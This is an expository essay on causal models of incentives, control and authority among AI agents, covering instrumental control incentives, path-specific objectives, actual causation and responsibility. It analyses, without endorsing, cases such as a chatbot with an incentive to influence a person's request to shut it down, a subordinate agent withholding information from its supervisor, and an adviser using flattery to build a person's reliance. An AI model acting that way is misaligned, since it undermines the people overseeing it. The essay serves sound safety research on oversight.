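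Soundness holds because changing the decision cannot affect X if no chain leads from the decision to X, and changing X cannot affect a utility if no chain leads from X to it. In either case, U_{X_d} equals U. To prove completeness, one builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along a chain from the decision through X to a utility copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so its only optimal choice is 1. If X took the value it has after a decision of 0, the agent's utility would be 0 instead of 1.

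For value of control, the chain can start at X, since the agent need not be able to affect X. However, we must first delete the arrows from observations that an optimal agent could ignore. In the diagram T → M → W → U, a chain leads from the test result T to the planner's earnings U, but a planner that earns 1 for any deployment can ignore the test result. Deleting the arrow from T to M breaks the chain, so this planner would gain nothing by controlling the test.

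A chain through the worker shows only that an incentive is possible. The earlier worker obeys on half of all versions and does the opposite on the rest, so the planner expects to earn 0.5 whichever response we substitute. The planner therefore has no incentive, even though a chain exists. Suppose we change only what the planner observes, so that it can see which kind of version it is dealing with. It can then choose the message that leads to a deployment and earn 1 every time. If we substituted the worker's response to the other message, the planner would earn 0, so it now has an incentive.

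A second worker can have a similar effect. Suppose the planner's message goes to two obedient workers, and a version goes live if either of them deploys it. The planner sends "deploy" and earns 1. If only the first worker acted as it does after "hold", the second would still deploy the version, so the planner has no incentive to control the first worker. The same is true of the second. But if both acted as they do after "hold", the planner would earn 0. Carey extends the definition from single variables to sets of them, and under the extended definition the planner has an incentive to control the pair.

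Nobody has yet established how often the incentive is present when the graph allows it, as Carey acknowledges. The graph also doesn't show how strong the incentive is. A planner that earned a penny per deployment would have the same graph as one that earned a million pounds.

### When the other agent adapts

The theory can apply to several agents if we assume that all but one follow fixed policies. Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that this is often unrealistic, because agents adapt. Their alternative is to treat a series of decisions as one choice of policy, which works only if the same agent makes all the decisions.

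This can matter a lot, as the earlier example of test reports shows. In that example, 40% of versions pass, and the worker gains 1 for deploying a version that passes and loses 1 for deploying one that doesn't. Suppose the worker's policy is to deploy whenever the planner reports "passed", and the planner earns 1 per deployment. If the worker's policy is fixed, the planner should report "passed" every time. The planner would then earn 1, but it would earn 0 if the worker acted as it does after "failed", so the planner has an incentive to control the worker.

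As before, a worker that knows the report is always the same never deploys. The planner then earns 0 whatever it reports, so the incentive is gone. The same happens in every Nash equilibrium of this game. If one report made deployment more likely than the other, the planner would always send that report. The report would then carry no information, so the worker would stop acting on it.

Adaptation can also give an agent a reason to influence another even when the diagram seems to rule it out. Carey notes that if another player observes and responds to an agent's policy, the two policies may affect each other through paths that aren't in the graph. In the earlier example of the safety check, suppose the planner gets 1 if the worker runs the check and loses 0.1 for each audit. The check happens before the audit, so no chain leads from the audit to the check. If the worker's policy is fixed,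 each audit only loses the planner 0.1. But if the worker runs the check only when it expects an audit, a planner that publicly commits to auditing every version gets 0.9 instead of 0. The structural causal games of Hammond and colleagues can represent such a commitment, but Carey leaves a full theory of incentives in games to future work.

A similar problem arises inside a single system. In actor-critic methods of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions to get high scores from a critic, which learns to predict the reward each action will bring. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control its surroundings, although it has no incentive to do so under the single-decision definition. Suppose a critic learned to score our planner's messages from the deployments that followed, and gave "deploy" 0.9 and "hold" 0.2. The planner would send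 "deploy" every time, even though the score depends only on the message and no causal chain leads through the worker to the score. If engineers reversed the worker's responses, the critic would learn new scores and the planner would switch to "hold".

Carey describes a reinforcement learner whose incentives depend on how we draw the diagram, even though the physical system is the same. The agent has an incentive to control the next state of its environment if we define it as the whole learner, but not if we define it as only the part that picks the highest-scoring action. Kenton and colleagues suggest using the single-decision criterion only when no other part of the model adapts to the intervention. By that test, the criterion suits a planner whose worker is a fixed script better than one whose worker learns.

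The definition also covers only optimal policies. This makes it possible to predict what a system will do without knowing how it works inside, as long as it is "smart enough", in Carey and colleagues' phrase, to do what helps it reach its goals. But a planner built on a language model may not have worked out how its worker responds, and may not be trying to maximise the payoff its engineers wrote down. An incentive gives the engineers reason to expect that a capable planner will try to steer the worker, but they still have to observe whether theirs does.

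### Side-effects and intentions

The planner that earns 1 for accuracy affects the worker only as a side effect. Carey's *impact incentive* covers such cases. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from where it would have been under a baseline policy. Under a baseline policy of always sending "hold", the worker deploys 20% of versions. If the planner acts optimally, it sends "deploy" for the 60% that pass, and the worker deploys 62%. The planner has an impact incentive on the worker's action but no instrumental control incentive. An impact incentive is possible on a graph if the decision has a chain of arrows to the variable and a chain to a utility, even if the two chains are separate.

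An incentive also differs from an intention. Carey builds on work by Joseph Halpern, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Francis Rhys Ward and others that defines intention by the reason a policy is better than some alternative. Suppose an agent chooses one policy over a worse one. It did so in order to influence X if the worse policy would have done at least as well as the chosen one, given the chosen policy's outcome for X. The full definition allows for sets of variables and counts only those in a smallest set that passes this test. Carey adds a reverse test, which is met if the chosen policy would do as badly as the worse one without its influence over X.

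The planner that earns 1 per deployment passes both tests, so it intends to influence the worker. It chooses "always deploy", which earns 0.9, over "always hold", which earns 0.2. "Always hold" would also earn 0.9 if the worker responded as it does to "deploy", and "always deploy" would earn only 0.2 if the worker responded as it does to "hold".

Suppose, however, that this planner receives a penalty of 0.8 for sending "deploy". "Deploy" now earns only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the planner does better to send "hold" every time and earn 0.2. It still has an instrumental control incentive, because it would earn 0.9 if it could send "hold" and have the worker respond as it does to "deploy". But it chooses "hold" to avoid the penalty, not to get the worker's response to "hold". If it sent "deploy" and the worker still acted as it does after "hold", the planner would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is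 less than the 0.2 it earns now.

| Planner's earnings | Effect of message on worker | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive (baseline "always hold") | Intention to influence worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per deployment | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 per accurate message | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| 1 per deployment, minus 0.8 for sending "deploy" | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |

Carey presents impact incentives as the broader category, covering side effects as well as any variable on which the agent has an instrumental control incentive. This holds for the incentives a graph allows, but it can fail for a particular baseline. The last planner is an example, because its optimal policy is the baseline and so has no impact.

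Intention also depends on what the agent believes, whereas the incentive depends on the actual situation. Suppose the planner that earns 1 per deployment wrongly believes that the worker ignores its messages. It then has the ability and the incentive to control the worker, but not the intention. A planner that wrongly believes an unresponsive worker is obedient has the intention without the ability or the incentive.

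### Taking the incentive away

Engineers who don't want a planner to try to steer a worker can change what the planner is rewarded for. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. Posts can change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the algorithm has an incentive to influence opinions. For example, emotional users may be easier to predict. The designers could instead reward the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. The algorithm can still affect opinions, but doing so no longer increases its reward.

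Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turn this into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of an agent's environment *delicate* if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. A *path-specific objective* rewards the agent only for the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, one works out what the delicate part would have been after a default action, holds it there, and compares the agent's options.

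Suppose our planner earns 1 if the worker deploys and another 0.5 if its message is accurate. For a version that failed the test, "hold" earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, but "deploy" earns 0.9, so the planner sends the wrong message. If the engineers treat the worker's action as delicate and choose "hold" as the default message, they calculate the planner's reward as if the worker deployed with probability 0.2 whatever the message. "Deploy" now earns 0.2 for a failing version and 0.7 for a passing one, while "hold" earns 0.7 for a failing version and 0.2 for a passing one. The planner therefore sends accurate messages, and the real worker deploys 62% of versions instead of 90%. The worker responds to each message as before, so the effect is still 0.7, but the planner no longer uses it to get deployments.

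The method doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say that it makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. People's political beliefs may be fairly stable, they suggest, but proving that a system is stable remains an open problem. Correlated variables can also make an agent act as if it had an incentive it lacks. Suppose the planner sends the same message to two workers and earns 1 only when the second one deploys. It has no incentive to control the first, but it will still send "deploy" to both every time. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if an incentive on another leads to the same decisions.

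The objective can also be hard to calculate. In the planner example, the engineers need only the 0.2, which they can measure by sending "hold". Farquhar and colleagues show that when an action has effects over several time steps, experiments generally cannot determine the path-specific effect, because it mixes what happens after the agent's action with what would have happened after the default. Engineers then need a model of the environment or further assumptions.

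Another approach is to penalise the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline. Carey points out that such a penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on that variable, because the agent has a reason to keep it at its baseline. Suppose the planner that earns 1 for accuracy loses 0.5 whenever the worker acts differently from how it would have after "hold". In the simplest model of the worker, the two messages lead to different actions on 70% of versions. Sending "deploy" for a passing version therefore earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 on average. The planner would earn 1 if the worker acted as it does after "hold", so it now has a stake in the worker's behaviour that it did not have before. Carey recommends such penalties when the designers know how the variable ought to behave and want the agent to defend it against other influences. If they only want the agent not to manipulate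 the variable, a path-specific objective is more suitable.

Under these definitions, which don't refer to authority, an agent may have an incentive to control whoever is in charge of it. Carey considers a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. What the chatbot writes can affect whether the person asks it to shut down, and shutting down ends the conversation. A causal chain therefore leads from the chatbot's decision, through the person's request, to the chatbot's reward, so the chatbot has an incentive to control how the person uses their authority to shut it down.

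One proposed remedy, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being told to shut down by just enough that it gains nothing from preventing the instruction. This removes the incentive to control the instruction, but Carey notes that it doesn't fully give the agent a reason to accept correction. For the agent to obey, its decision must depend on the instruction. Everitt and colleagues define a variable as having a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. When 40% of versions pass and the planner reports truthfully, the worker earns 0.4 on average by following the reports and at most 0 by ignoring them, so every optimal policy responds to the planner. The worker would have the same reason to follow the reports even if the planner had no authority over it.

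## Authority that makes no measurable difference

A supervisor's actions can have zero total effect on a worker under its authority if the worker never provokes a veto, if two supervisors give the same order, if the supervisor orders what the worker would have done anyway, or if the worker disobeys. Other causal tests can detect the supervisor's control in every case except disobedience, where there is none, but they need information that a test of total effect does not.

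### The unused veto

Suppose a worker agent can test a new software version fully or skip most of the tests. A supervisor agent then approves or blocks the version. The worker gains 1 if the supervisor approves a fully tested version, 2 if it approves a poorly tested one, and 0 if it blocks the version. The supervisor loses 2 if it approves a poorly tested version and 1 if it blocks one, so it would block every poorly tested version. The worker knows this and always runs the full tests. After a year, the logs contain only full tests and approvals, as they might if the supervisor approved every version without checking it.

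Like the audits in the earlier example, the verdict comes after the worker has acted, so setting it changes nothing:

P(shortcut | do(approve)) − P(shortcut | do(block)) = 0 − 0 = 0

Secretly replacing the supervisor's whole policy has no effect either, as long as the worker still expects the supervisor to block shortcuts. But if the engineers announce that the supervisor will now approve everything, the worker takes the shortcut every time, which is an effect of 1.

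In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of influence the *rule of anticipated reactions*. People often avoid doing what they expect a powerful person to object to, so an observer sees no order and no refusal.

The result of the announced test still depends on the baseline. If the supervisor blocks shortcuts with probability b, a shortcut earns the worker 2(1 − b) on average, compared with 1 for a full test, so the worker takes the shortcut only if b is below one half. Announcing that the supervisor will block 60% of shortcuts instead of all of them therefore has no effect, while announcing that it will block 40% has an effect of 1. An engineer who tried only the 60% announcement would conclude that the veto didn't matter.

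The result also depends on whether the worker finds the veto credible. Suppose blocking a version now lowers the supervisor's payoff by 3 instead of 1. Approving a shortcut lowers it by only 2, so a supervisor faced with one would do better to approve it. A supervisor policy of blocking shortcuts and a worker policy of never taking them still form a Nash equilibrium, because the supervisor never has to carry out the threat. A stricter standard, *subgame perfect equilibrium*, requires each policy to be the best one even in situations that never arise. By this standard the supervisor approves shortcuts and the worker takes them, so the worker would behave the same way if the supervisor announced that it would approve everything. Hammond and colleagues can represent either standard in their causal games, but the modeller has to choose one and can't tell from a year of approvals which is right.

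Engineers could send the supervisor a fake shortcut to find out how it would respond, but this would not show what the worker expects. If somebody had switched the supervisor off months ago without telling the worker, the worker would still test everything, and the announcement would still have an effect of 1. The announced test therefore measures the influence of the supervisor's reputation, which may continue after the supervisor can no longer block anything. The announced test would also give an effect of 1 for an agent with no authority that had threatened to delete the worker's files if the worker took shortcuts.

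In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), the political scientist Jack Nagel dealt with anticipated reactions by looking at preferences instead of actions. He defined A as having power over an outcome if A's preferences about that outcome cause it or could cause it. Applying this to the supervisor means making it indifferent to shortcuts and letting the worker learn of the change. The supervisor would then have no reason to block shortcuts and the worker would start taking them, so the supervisor's preference has an effect of 1 even though its verdict has none.

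One problem with this definition is that it counts an agent's consideration for others as power they have over it. A worker might run heavy tests only at night because other agents prefer a fast network during the day. By Nagel's definition, those agents have power over the worker's schedule, although they have no veto and no authority. Preferences are also hard to change in isolation. Engineers would have to rewrite the supervisor's instructions or retrain it, and either could change more than its attitude to shortcuts.

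### Two supervisors give the same order

Suppose a security supervisor and a release supervisor both order a worker to withdraw a version, and the worker would obey either of them. If either supervisor had said nothing, the worker would still have withdrawn the version on the other's order. Neither order makes a difference by itself, but the version would have stayed live if neither supervisor had given the order.

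The basic test can still detect some control when it averages across many versions. If the release supervisor orders withdrawal for 90% of versions, independently of the security supervisor, then the security supervisor's order has a total effect of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on the probability of withdrawal. But when both supervisors order the withdrawal of a particular version, this average doesn't settle which of them caused it.

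Philosophers call the cause of a particular event an *actual cause*. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined it for structural causal models in 2001 and updated the definition in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it further. In this modified version, X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- X and the outcome both happened;
- changing X would have prevented the outcome if we held some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had;
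- no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If we cancel only the security supervisor's order, the worker still withdraws the version. Holding the release supervisor's order at its actual value doesn't change this, because that supervisor did give the order. The same is true if we cancel only the release supervisor's order. If we cancel both, the version stays live, so the two orders together are the cause and each alone is only part of a cause.

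The original and updated definitions also let us set other variables to values they did not have. If we suppose that the release supervisor stayed silent, the worker withdraws the version only if the security supervisor orders it. As a safeguard, the definitions require that the actual order still be enough for the outcome after this change, even if we return other variables to their actual values. It is enough here, so each order is a cause in its own right.

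The safeguard is stronger in the updated definition. Suppose the security supervisor authorises a deputy to order the withdrawal, but the deputy never does, and the worker acts on a direct order from the release supervisor. Under the original definition, the authorisation is a cause of the withdrawal, because it would have mattered if the deputy had spoken and the release supervisor had not. The updated definition also requires the withdrawal to happen when both of them are silent. It wouldn't, so the authorisation is not a cause under the updated definition, and it isn't one under the modified definition either. Halpern's version of this example, taken from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, uses guns instead of orders.

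### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend the original definition to measure how close a cause came to being decisive. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. For the security supervisor's order, we need to change only the release supervisor's order, so k is 1 and the degree is one half. The release supervisor's order has the same degree. If ten supervisors had given the same order, each order would have a degree of one tenth.

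These degrees can add up to more than 1. If the worker needed both orders before it would withdraw a version, cancelling either order would keep the version live, so each would have a degree of 1. The degrees also do not depend on authority. If an intruder forged the release supervisor's order and the worker believed it, the forged order would have a degree of one half, the same as the security supervisor's genuine order.

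Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which is roughly the responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what it knows when it acts. Suppose the security supervisor thinks there is an even chance that its colleague will give the same order. Its responsibility will be 0.5 if the colleague does and 1 if the colleague doesn't, so its degree of blame is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

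Small changes to the model can alter all these results. Suppose the release supervisor's order arrives after the worker has begun the withdrawal. We can add a variable for whether the worker acted on that order, and its actual value is "no". If we hold it at "no" and cancel the security supervisor's order, the version stays live, so the security supervisor's order is now the sole cause. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing systems of autonomous agents, removes commands that never affected the outcome before it applies the modified definition to the rest.

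Halpern shows that extra variables can change which orders count as full causes, even when both orders arrive together. Suppose the logs record whether the worker acted on the security order alone, on the release order alone, or on both. If we hold the two "alone" variables at "no" and cancel the security order, the worker no longer has a basis for the withdrawal. The security order is therefore a full cause under the modified definition, and so is the release order. If the logs record only whether the worker acted on the release order alone, the security order is the sole cause. The worker behaves the same way in all these models. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because the choice of variables reflects what we want to know about how the outcome came about. But it also lets engineers change the apparent cause by changing the format of the logs. *Causes and Explanations*, the paper in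 which Halpern and Pearl set out the updated definition, accepts that the choice of model is ultimately subjective.

### When one order outranks the other

In a standard example, a major and a sergeant both order a corporal to charge. The corporal charges, but would have followed the major if their orders had conflicted. It seems natural to say that the major's order was the cause.

Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), use a version of this case to show that we must choose carefully which values a variable can take. If the major can only order a charge or stay silent, the two officers are interchangeable, since the corporal charges if either of them gives the order. If the major can also order a halt, that order would have stopped the corporal whatever the sergeant said, so only the major's order makes a difference by itself.

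With the halt included, the major's order is the only cause under the modified definition. The sergeant's order is also a cause under the original and updated definitions, because it would have been decisive if the major had stayed silent. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the major's order a degree of responsibility of 1 and the sergeant's a degree of one half. *What caused what?* (2017) treats the sergeant's inclusion as a possible flaw in the older definitions, and its own account, based on information theory, makes the major's order the sole cause. Halpern and Pearl excluded the sergeant's order by explicitly modeling how the major's order overrides it.

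| Case | Original definition | Updated definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two orders is enough | Each order | Each order | The two orders together |
| Both orders are necessary | Each order | Each order | Each order |
| A deputy has authority to give an order but never does; another supervisor orders directly | The authorisation and the direct order | The direct order | The direct order |
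| A major and a sergeant order a charge; the major could have ordered a halt | Each order | Each order | The major's order |

Including the halt in the model also means that the major's silence can be a cause. If the sergeant orders a charge and the major says nothing, the order and the silence both cause the charge, because the major could have prevented it by ordering a halt. The automated method in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) also identifies the major and the sergeant as jointly responsible in this case. A supervisor can therefore be a cause of a decision just by letting it stand, provided the model includes the order the supervisor could have given.

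### Causes as abilities

These results suggest a connection between causing an outcome and having been able to prevent it, which *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) makes precise. The paper turns a structural causal model into a game in which each agent chooses its action when its variable comes up in the causal order. Under the modified definition, a group's actions are a cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy in this game that would have prevented the outcome, given that the other agents acted as the model prescribes and the right variables are held at their actual values.

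In the case of the duplicate orders, neither supervisor alone could have kept the version live, but together they could. The group must be as small as possible, because the two supervisors and an idle third agent could also have kept the version live, yet the third agent's inaction is not part of the cause.

Kerkhove and colleagues' own example is a car with an obstacle detector, a driving assistant and a distracted human driver. The detector signals an obstacle, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The car would have crashed if the detector had not signalled or the assistant had not braked, so each is a cause of the safe outcome. The driver is not a cause, because in the model the driver can only keep driving or brake, and neither would have led to a collision once the assistant had braked. Yet Kerkhove and colleagues describe the driver as always able to take full control. If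 the model let the driver override the assistant's brakes, the driver's decision not to override them would be a cause, like the major's silence.

With this approach, we can credit agents with what they could have done, but only if we know their options and how everyone else would have responded. Except in the simplest cases, we must also know in advance which variables to hold fixed. The results apply to one setting of the background factors at a time, and only to models without chance or feedback. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the general idea to systems with chance, where responsibility depends on the agents' capabilities as well as the strategies they chose. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete even under the modified definition, so no known method is fast for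 every large model. *AUDITA* checks every possibility, but only within a limited part of each incident.

### An order to do what the worker would do anyway

Suppose a supervisor orders a worker to check the licence of every software library it installs. The worker already does this to avoid legal trouble for its users. It checks every licence with or without the order, so the order's total effect is 1 − 1 = 0.

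This result fits two different kinds of worker. An obedient worker checks licences if it wants to or if the supervisor tells it to, while an independent worker checks them only if it wants to. Either reason is enough for the obedient worker, so the supervisor's order has a degree of responsibility of one half. The order has no effect on the independent worker, so its degree of responsibility there is zero. The logs would be identical as long as both workers want to check licences.

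The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that power over someone can make that person unfree even if it is never used. His main example in *Just Freedom* (2014) is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, indulges her in almost everything, but law and custom would let him stop her if he changed his mind. Pettit concludes that Nora is not free, even when Torvald leaves her alone. He compares her to a horse whose rider has let the reins go loose but is still in the saddle.

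Pettit is concerned with power that the people under it cannot keep in check, so he wouldn't object to every supervisor with an unused right to give orders. But his argument suggests a better test for the obedient and independent workers, which is to see what happens when the supervisor and the worker want different things. In symbols, if the worker would prefer not to check licences, the effect of the order is

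P(check | do(order), worker prefers not to) − P(check | do(no order), worker prefers not to)

This is 1 for the obedient worker and 0 for the independent one.

Many workers will fall between these extremes. De Luca (2023), in *Power Relations in Game Theory*, describes A as having power over B to the extent that B acts to increase A's utility as well as its own. In the simplest version, B maximises a weighted average of the two, with weight c on A's utility and 1 − c on its own. De Luca applies this to the prisoner's dilemma, where both players normally defect and score −5 each. If one player weights both scores equally, it cooperates whatever the other does. The other still defects and scores 0, while the cooperating player scores −6.

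With De Luca's weights, the supervisor's authority is measurable only when its aims conflict with the worker's. If both prefer to check licences, the worker checks them whatever weight c it gives the supervisor's interests. Now suppose a check benefits the supervisor by 3 but harms the worker by 2. The worker checks if 3c is greater than 2(1 − c), so c must be above 0.4. If the harm rises to 6, c must be above about 0.67. A worker with c = 0.5 would check in the mild conflict but not in the serious one. Engineers who tested only mild conflicts would overestimate how far the supervisor could direct it.

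Engineers can create a conflict between the supervisor and the worker in two ways, which may give different results. They can change the supervisor's instructions, for example by having it tell the worker to skip the checks, but a worker that obeys most orders might refuse this one because it seems harmful. They can instead change the worker's objective, but the modified worker may also differ in how readily it obeys. Either way, they are testing behavior the worker has never needed in normal operation, so they can't check their prediction against its records.

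An agent can also win a conflict without having authority, because the worker may give in to persuasion or threats. De Luca deliberately leaves aside where the weights come from, so a worker that values the supervisor's interests out of goodwill has the same c as one that defers to the supervisor's position.

### A legitimate order that the worker disobeys

Suppose a supervisor has the authority to order a worker to stop and does so, but the worker carries on. The worker would also have carried on without the order, so the order's effect is zero. Unlike the other cases, this one involves no hidden control, because the worker wasn't anticipating a veto, following another supervisor's order or already doing what the supervisor wanted. If the worker would also ignore an announced change in the supervisor's policy, the effect is zero however we intervene.

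In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explains authority in terms of reasons. He gives the example of two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. Her decision gives them a reason to do as she says, which replaces the reasons she was supposed to weigh for them. They have this reason even if one of them refuses to comply, and his refusal breaches their arrangement only because she had the authority to decide. Similarly, the worker's disobedience doesn't show that the supervisor lacked the right to stop it.

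This would be a serious objection to a causal definition of authority, but not to a definition of actual control. Anyone who needs to know whether the supervisor can shut down a faulty worker should be told "no", and changing the definition to give a different answer would hide the problem.

We can represent authority in a causal model by adding a variable for what the worker is *required* to do. The supervisor's order then changes the requirement from "carry on" to "stop", an effect of 1, even though the worker's action doesn't change. *AUDITA* treats failures to act similarly. When an agent had a duty to intervene and did not, for example by never sending an order to halt, the absence of the order becomes a variable that can be a cause of what followed. The drawback is that somebody has to specify these requirements and duties from the rules of the system, because no experiment on the agents'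 behaviour could reveal them.

Authority and control aren't entirely separate, even for Raz. Much of his case for political authority rests on its ability to coordinate people, and a government that nobody obeyed could not coordinate anyone. Similarly, a supervisor keeps its authority if its workers ignore one order, but if they ignore all of its orders, it can no longer coordinate them, and the engineers have a reason to give the authority to an agent that can.

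## Influence that carries no authority

Under a causal test, an agent can also count as controlling another when it has no right to direct anyone. For example, a tester reports whether a new version is sound, and a supervisor with no time to check it approves it only if the report is good. A client asks a translation agent for French or German and gets the language it asked for. A warehouse robot turns back from a blocked aisle, and another robot sees this and takes a different route. If we secretly change the report, the request or the first robot's movement, the other agent always acts differently, so the total effect is 1 in each case. Yet the tester works for the supervisor, the translation agent takes orders from the company that runs it, and the robot that turned back may not detect the other one.

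Announcing the intervention removes some of these effects. A supervisor learns nothing from a report if it knows somebody has set the report's contents, and a robot has no reason to avoid an aisle if it knows somebody forced another robot to turn round. But the client's request still works, because the translation agent doesn't treat it as evidence. An effect that disappears on announcement doesn't show a lack of authority either. In the earlier example of the test reports, the announcement removed the planner's whole effect on the worker, whatever authority the planner had.

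### When a subordinate settles the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate choose at most one of three or more projects, which look identical until someone investigates. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Otherwise, each learns nothing.

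An informed superior picks the project it likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, it proposes its own favourite and the superior accepts. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead, because in the model some projects are so bad that choosing at random is worse than doing nothing.

Suppose the superior is informed with probability E = 0.3 and the subordinate, independently, with probability e = 0.6. The superior then decides on its own information in 30% of cases. The subordinate's proposal prevails in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and neither is informed in the remaining 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. The subordinate therefore settles more decisions than the superior, although the superior could overrule any of them. If the superior can't check proposals and somebody secretly swaps one project for another in the proposal, the decision changes whenever the superior is uninformed, so the total effect of the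 proposal is 0.7.

The superior accepts because the two agents' interests partly coincide. Let B be the superior's gain from its own favourite project and b the subordinate's gain from its own. When the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, the superior expects a share α of B, and when the superior's favourite goes ahead, the subordinate expects a share β of b. Before the costs of investigating, they expect to earn

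superior: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

subordinate: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b

As long as α is above zero, an uninformed superior does better to accept a proposal than to do nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out an exception, in which the subordinate might favour a project that would leave the superior worse off than no project. If the subordinate can supply evidence that the superior can check, the superior can withhold approval until the evidence rules that project out. Its formal authority then has an effect even when it is uninformed.

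Suppose the superior hands the right to decide to the subordinate, and both are as likely to be informed as before. The result changes only if both are informed and they prefer different projects. Both are informed with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so if they disagree half the time, moving the formal authority changes 9% of decisions. With B and b both equal to 10 and α and β both equal to 0.5, the superior's expected earnings fall from 5.1 to 4.2 and the subordinate's rise from 5.7 to 6.6.

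In the full model, each agent decides how hard to investigate, so E and e can change. The subordinate investigates less when the superior is more likely to overrule it. If a heavier workload reduces E from 0.3 to 0.1, the subordinate's proposals would prevail in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of cases even if it investigated no harder than before, and the model predicts that it will investigate harder. So a supervisor can lose much of its control without any change in its authority. The plan approvals in Claude Code are an extreme case, since the software grants them without any review by the lead, so E is effectively 0.

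The subordinate may have a reason to keep the superior uninformed. With the numbers above, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 = 5 if the superior learns what the projects are worth, and 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the superior doesn't. Aghion and Tirole show that if e is greater than β, a subordinate will withhold information that would make the superior's investigation easier.

### An adviser that can only talk

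The subordinate in that model has a job in the organisation. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, instead considers an AI that can only give advice, which a person is always free to ignore. He gives the example of somebody who uses an assistant for driving directions, gradually stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

The model works in rounds. In round t, the person is in situation x_t and the adviser sends message m_t. The person follows the advice with probability ε_t and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

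x_{t+1} ~ (1 − ε_t) T₀(· | x_t) + ε_t D(· | x_t, m_t)

Here T₀ gives the probabilities of each next situation if the person acts on their own, D gives them if the person does as the message directs, and "~" means that the next situation is drawn from the mixture. The share of behaviour that follows advice then changes too:

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ) ε_t + η(m_t)(1 − ε_t)

Reliance fades at rate δ, and η(m_t) is how strongly the message m_t builds it. Flattering messages, for example, have a high η. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0 and η is 0.1, reliance rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. The adviser can therefore increase its future influence through what it says now.

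Oberman defines the adviser's power as the furthest it could move the person's behaviour from this default:

Dev(x, ε) = the largest value, over all advice policies σ, of TV(f^{σ,ε}, f^{T₀})

TV is the total variation distance, and each f records how much time the person spends in each situation taking each action, with later rounds counting for less. Within a single round, the distance can't exceed ε. Oberman presents the measure as a formal version of Dahl's definition, with T₀ as what the person would "otherwise" do. However, the measure covers everything the adviser could say, so an adviser that only recommends what the person was going to do anyway has as much power as one that misleads them.

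His worked example shows when an adviser would try to build reliance. In each round, a person chooses between an easy task and a hard one that they value, and without advice they always choose the hard one. The adviser earns the person's approval, which is higher by ε when the person relies more on the adviser. It can give the most helpful answer it has, or a "cultivating" message that earns 0.1 less approval now but closes 1% of the gap between ε and 1. Both messages recommend the easy task. The adviser values each round at 95% of the round before, reliance doesn't fade during a session, and ε returns to 0 when the session ends.

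A cultivating message in the first round raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. In a session of fifteen rounds, this is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

which is less than the 0.1 it costs, so the best policy is never to cultivate. A sixteenth round brings the total to about 0.102, and cultivating now pays. The switch is sharp, but its effect on the person is small. Only the first message is worth using this way, and it moves ε from 0 to 0.01. If the session never ended, the same adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time.

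Anyone limiting how much one agent may influence another therefore can't rely on a single measurement at the start. Oberman proves that certifying a low ε at deployment puts no useful limit on what the person may later lose, because the adviser can raise ε afterwards. Enforcing a cap on ε throughout does limit how much the adviser can later reduce the person's ability to secure what they want, but it doesn't undo changes the adviser has already brought about.

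The model describes advice to a human, and Oberman calls its equation for reliance a deliberate caricature. Some of his assumptions would easily carry over to an AI agent. He assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, which is realistic between agents that exchange text. The default T₀ may even be easier to observe for an AI agent, because engineers can run the agent without its adviser.

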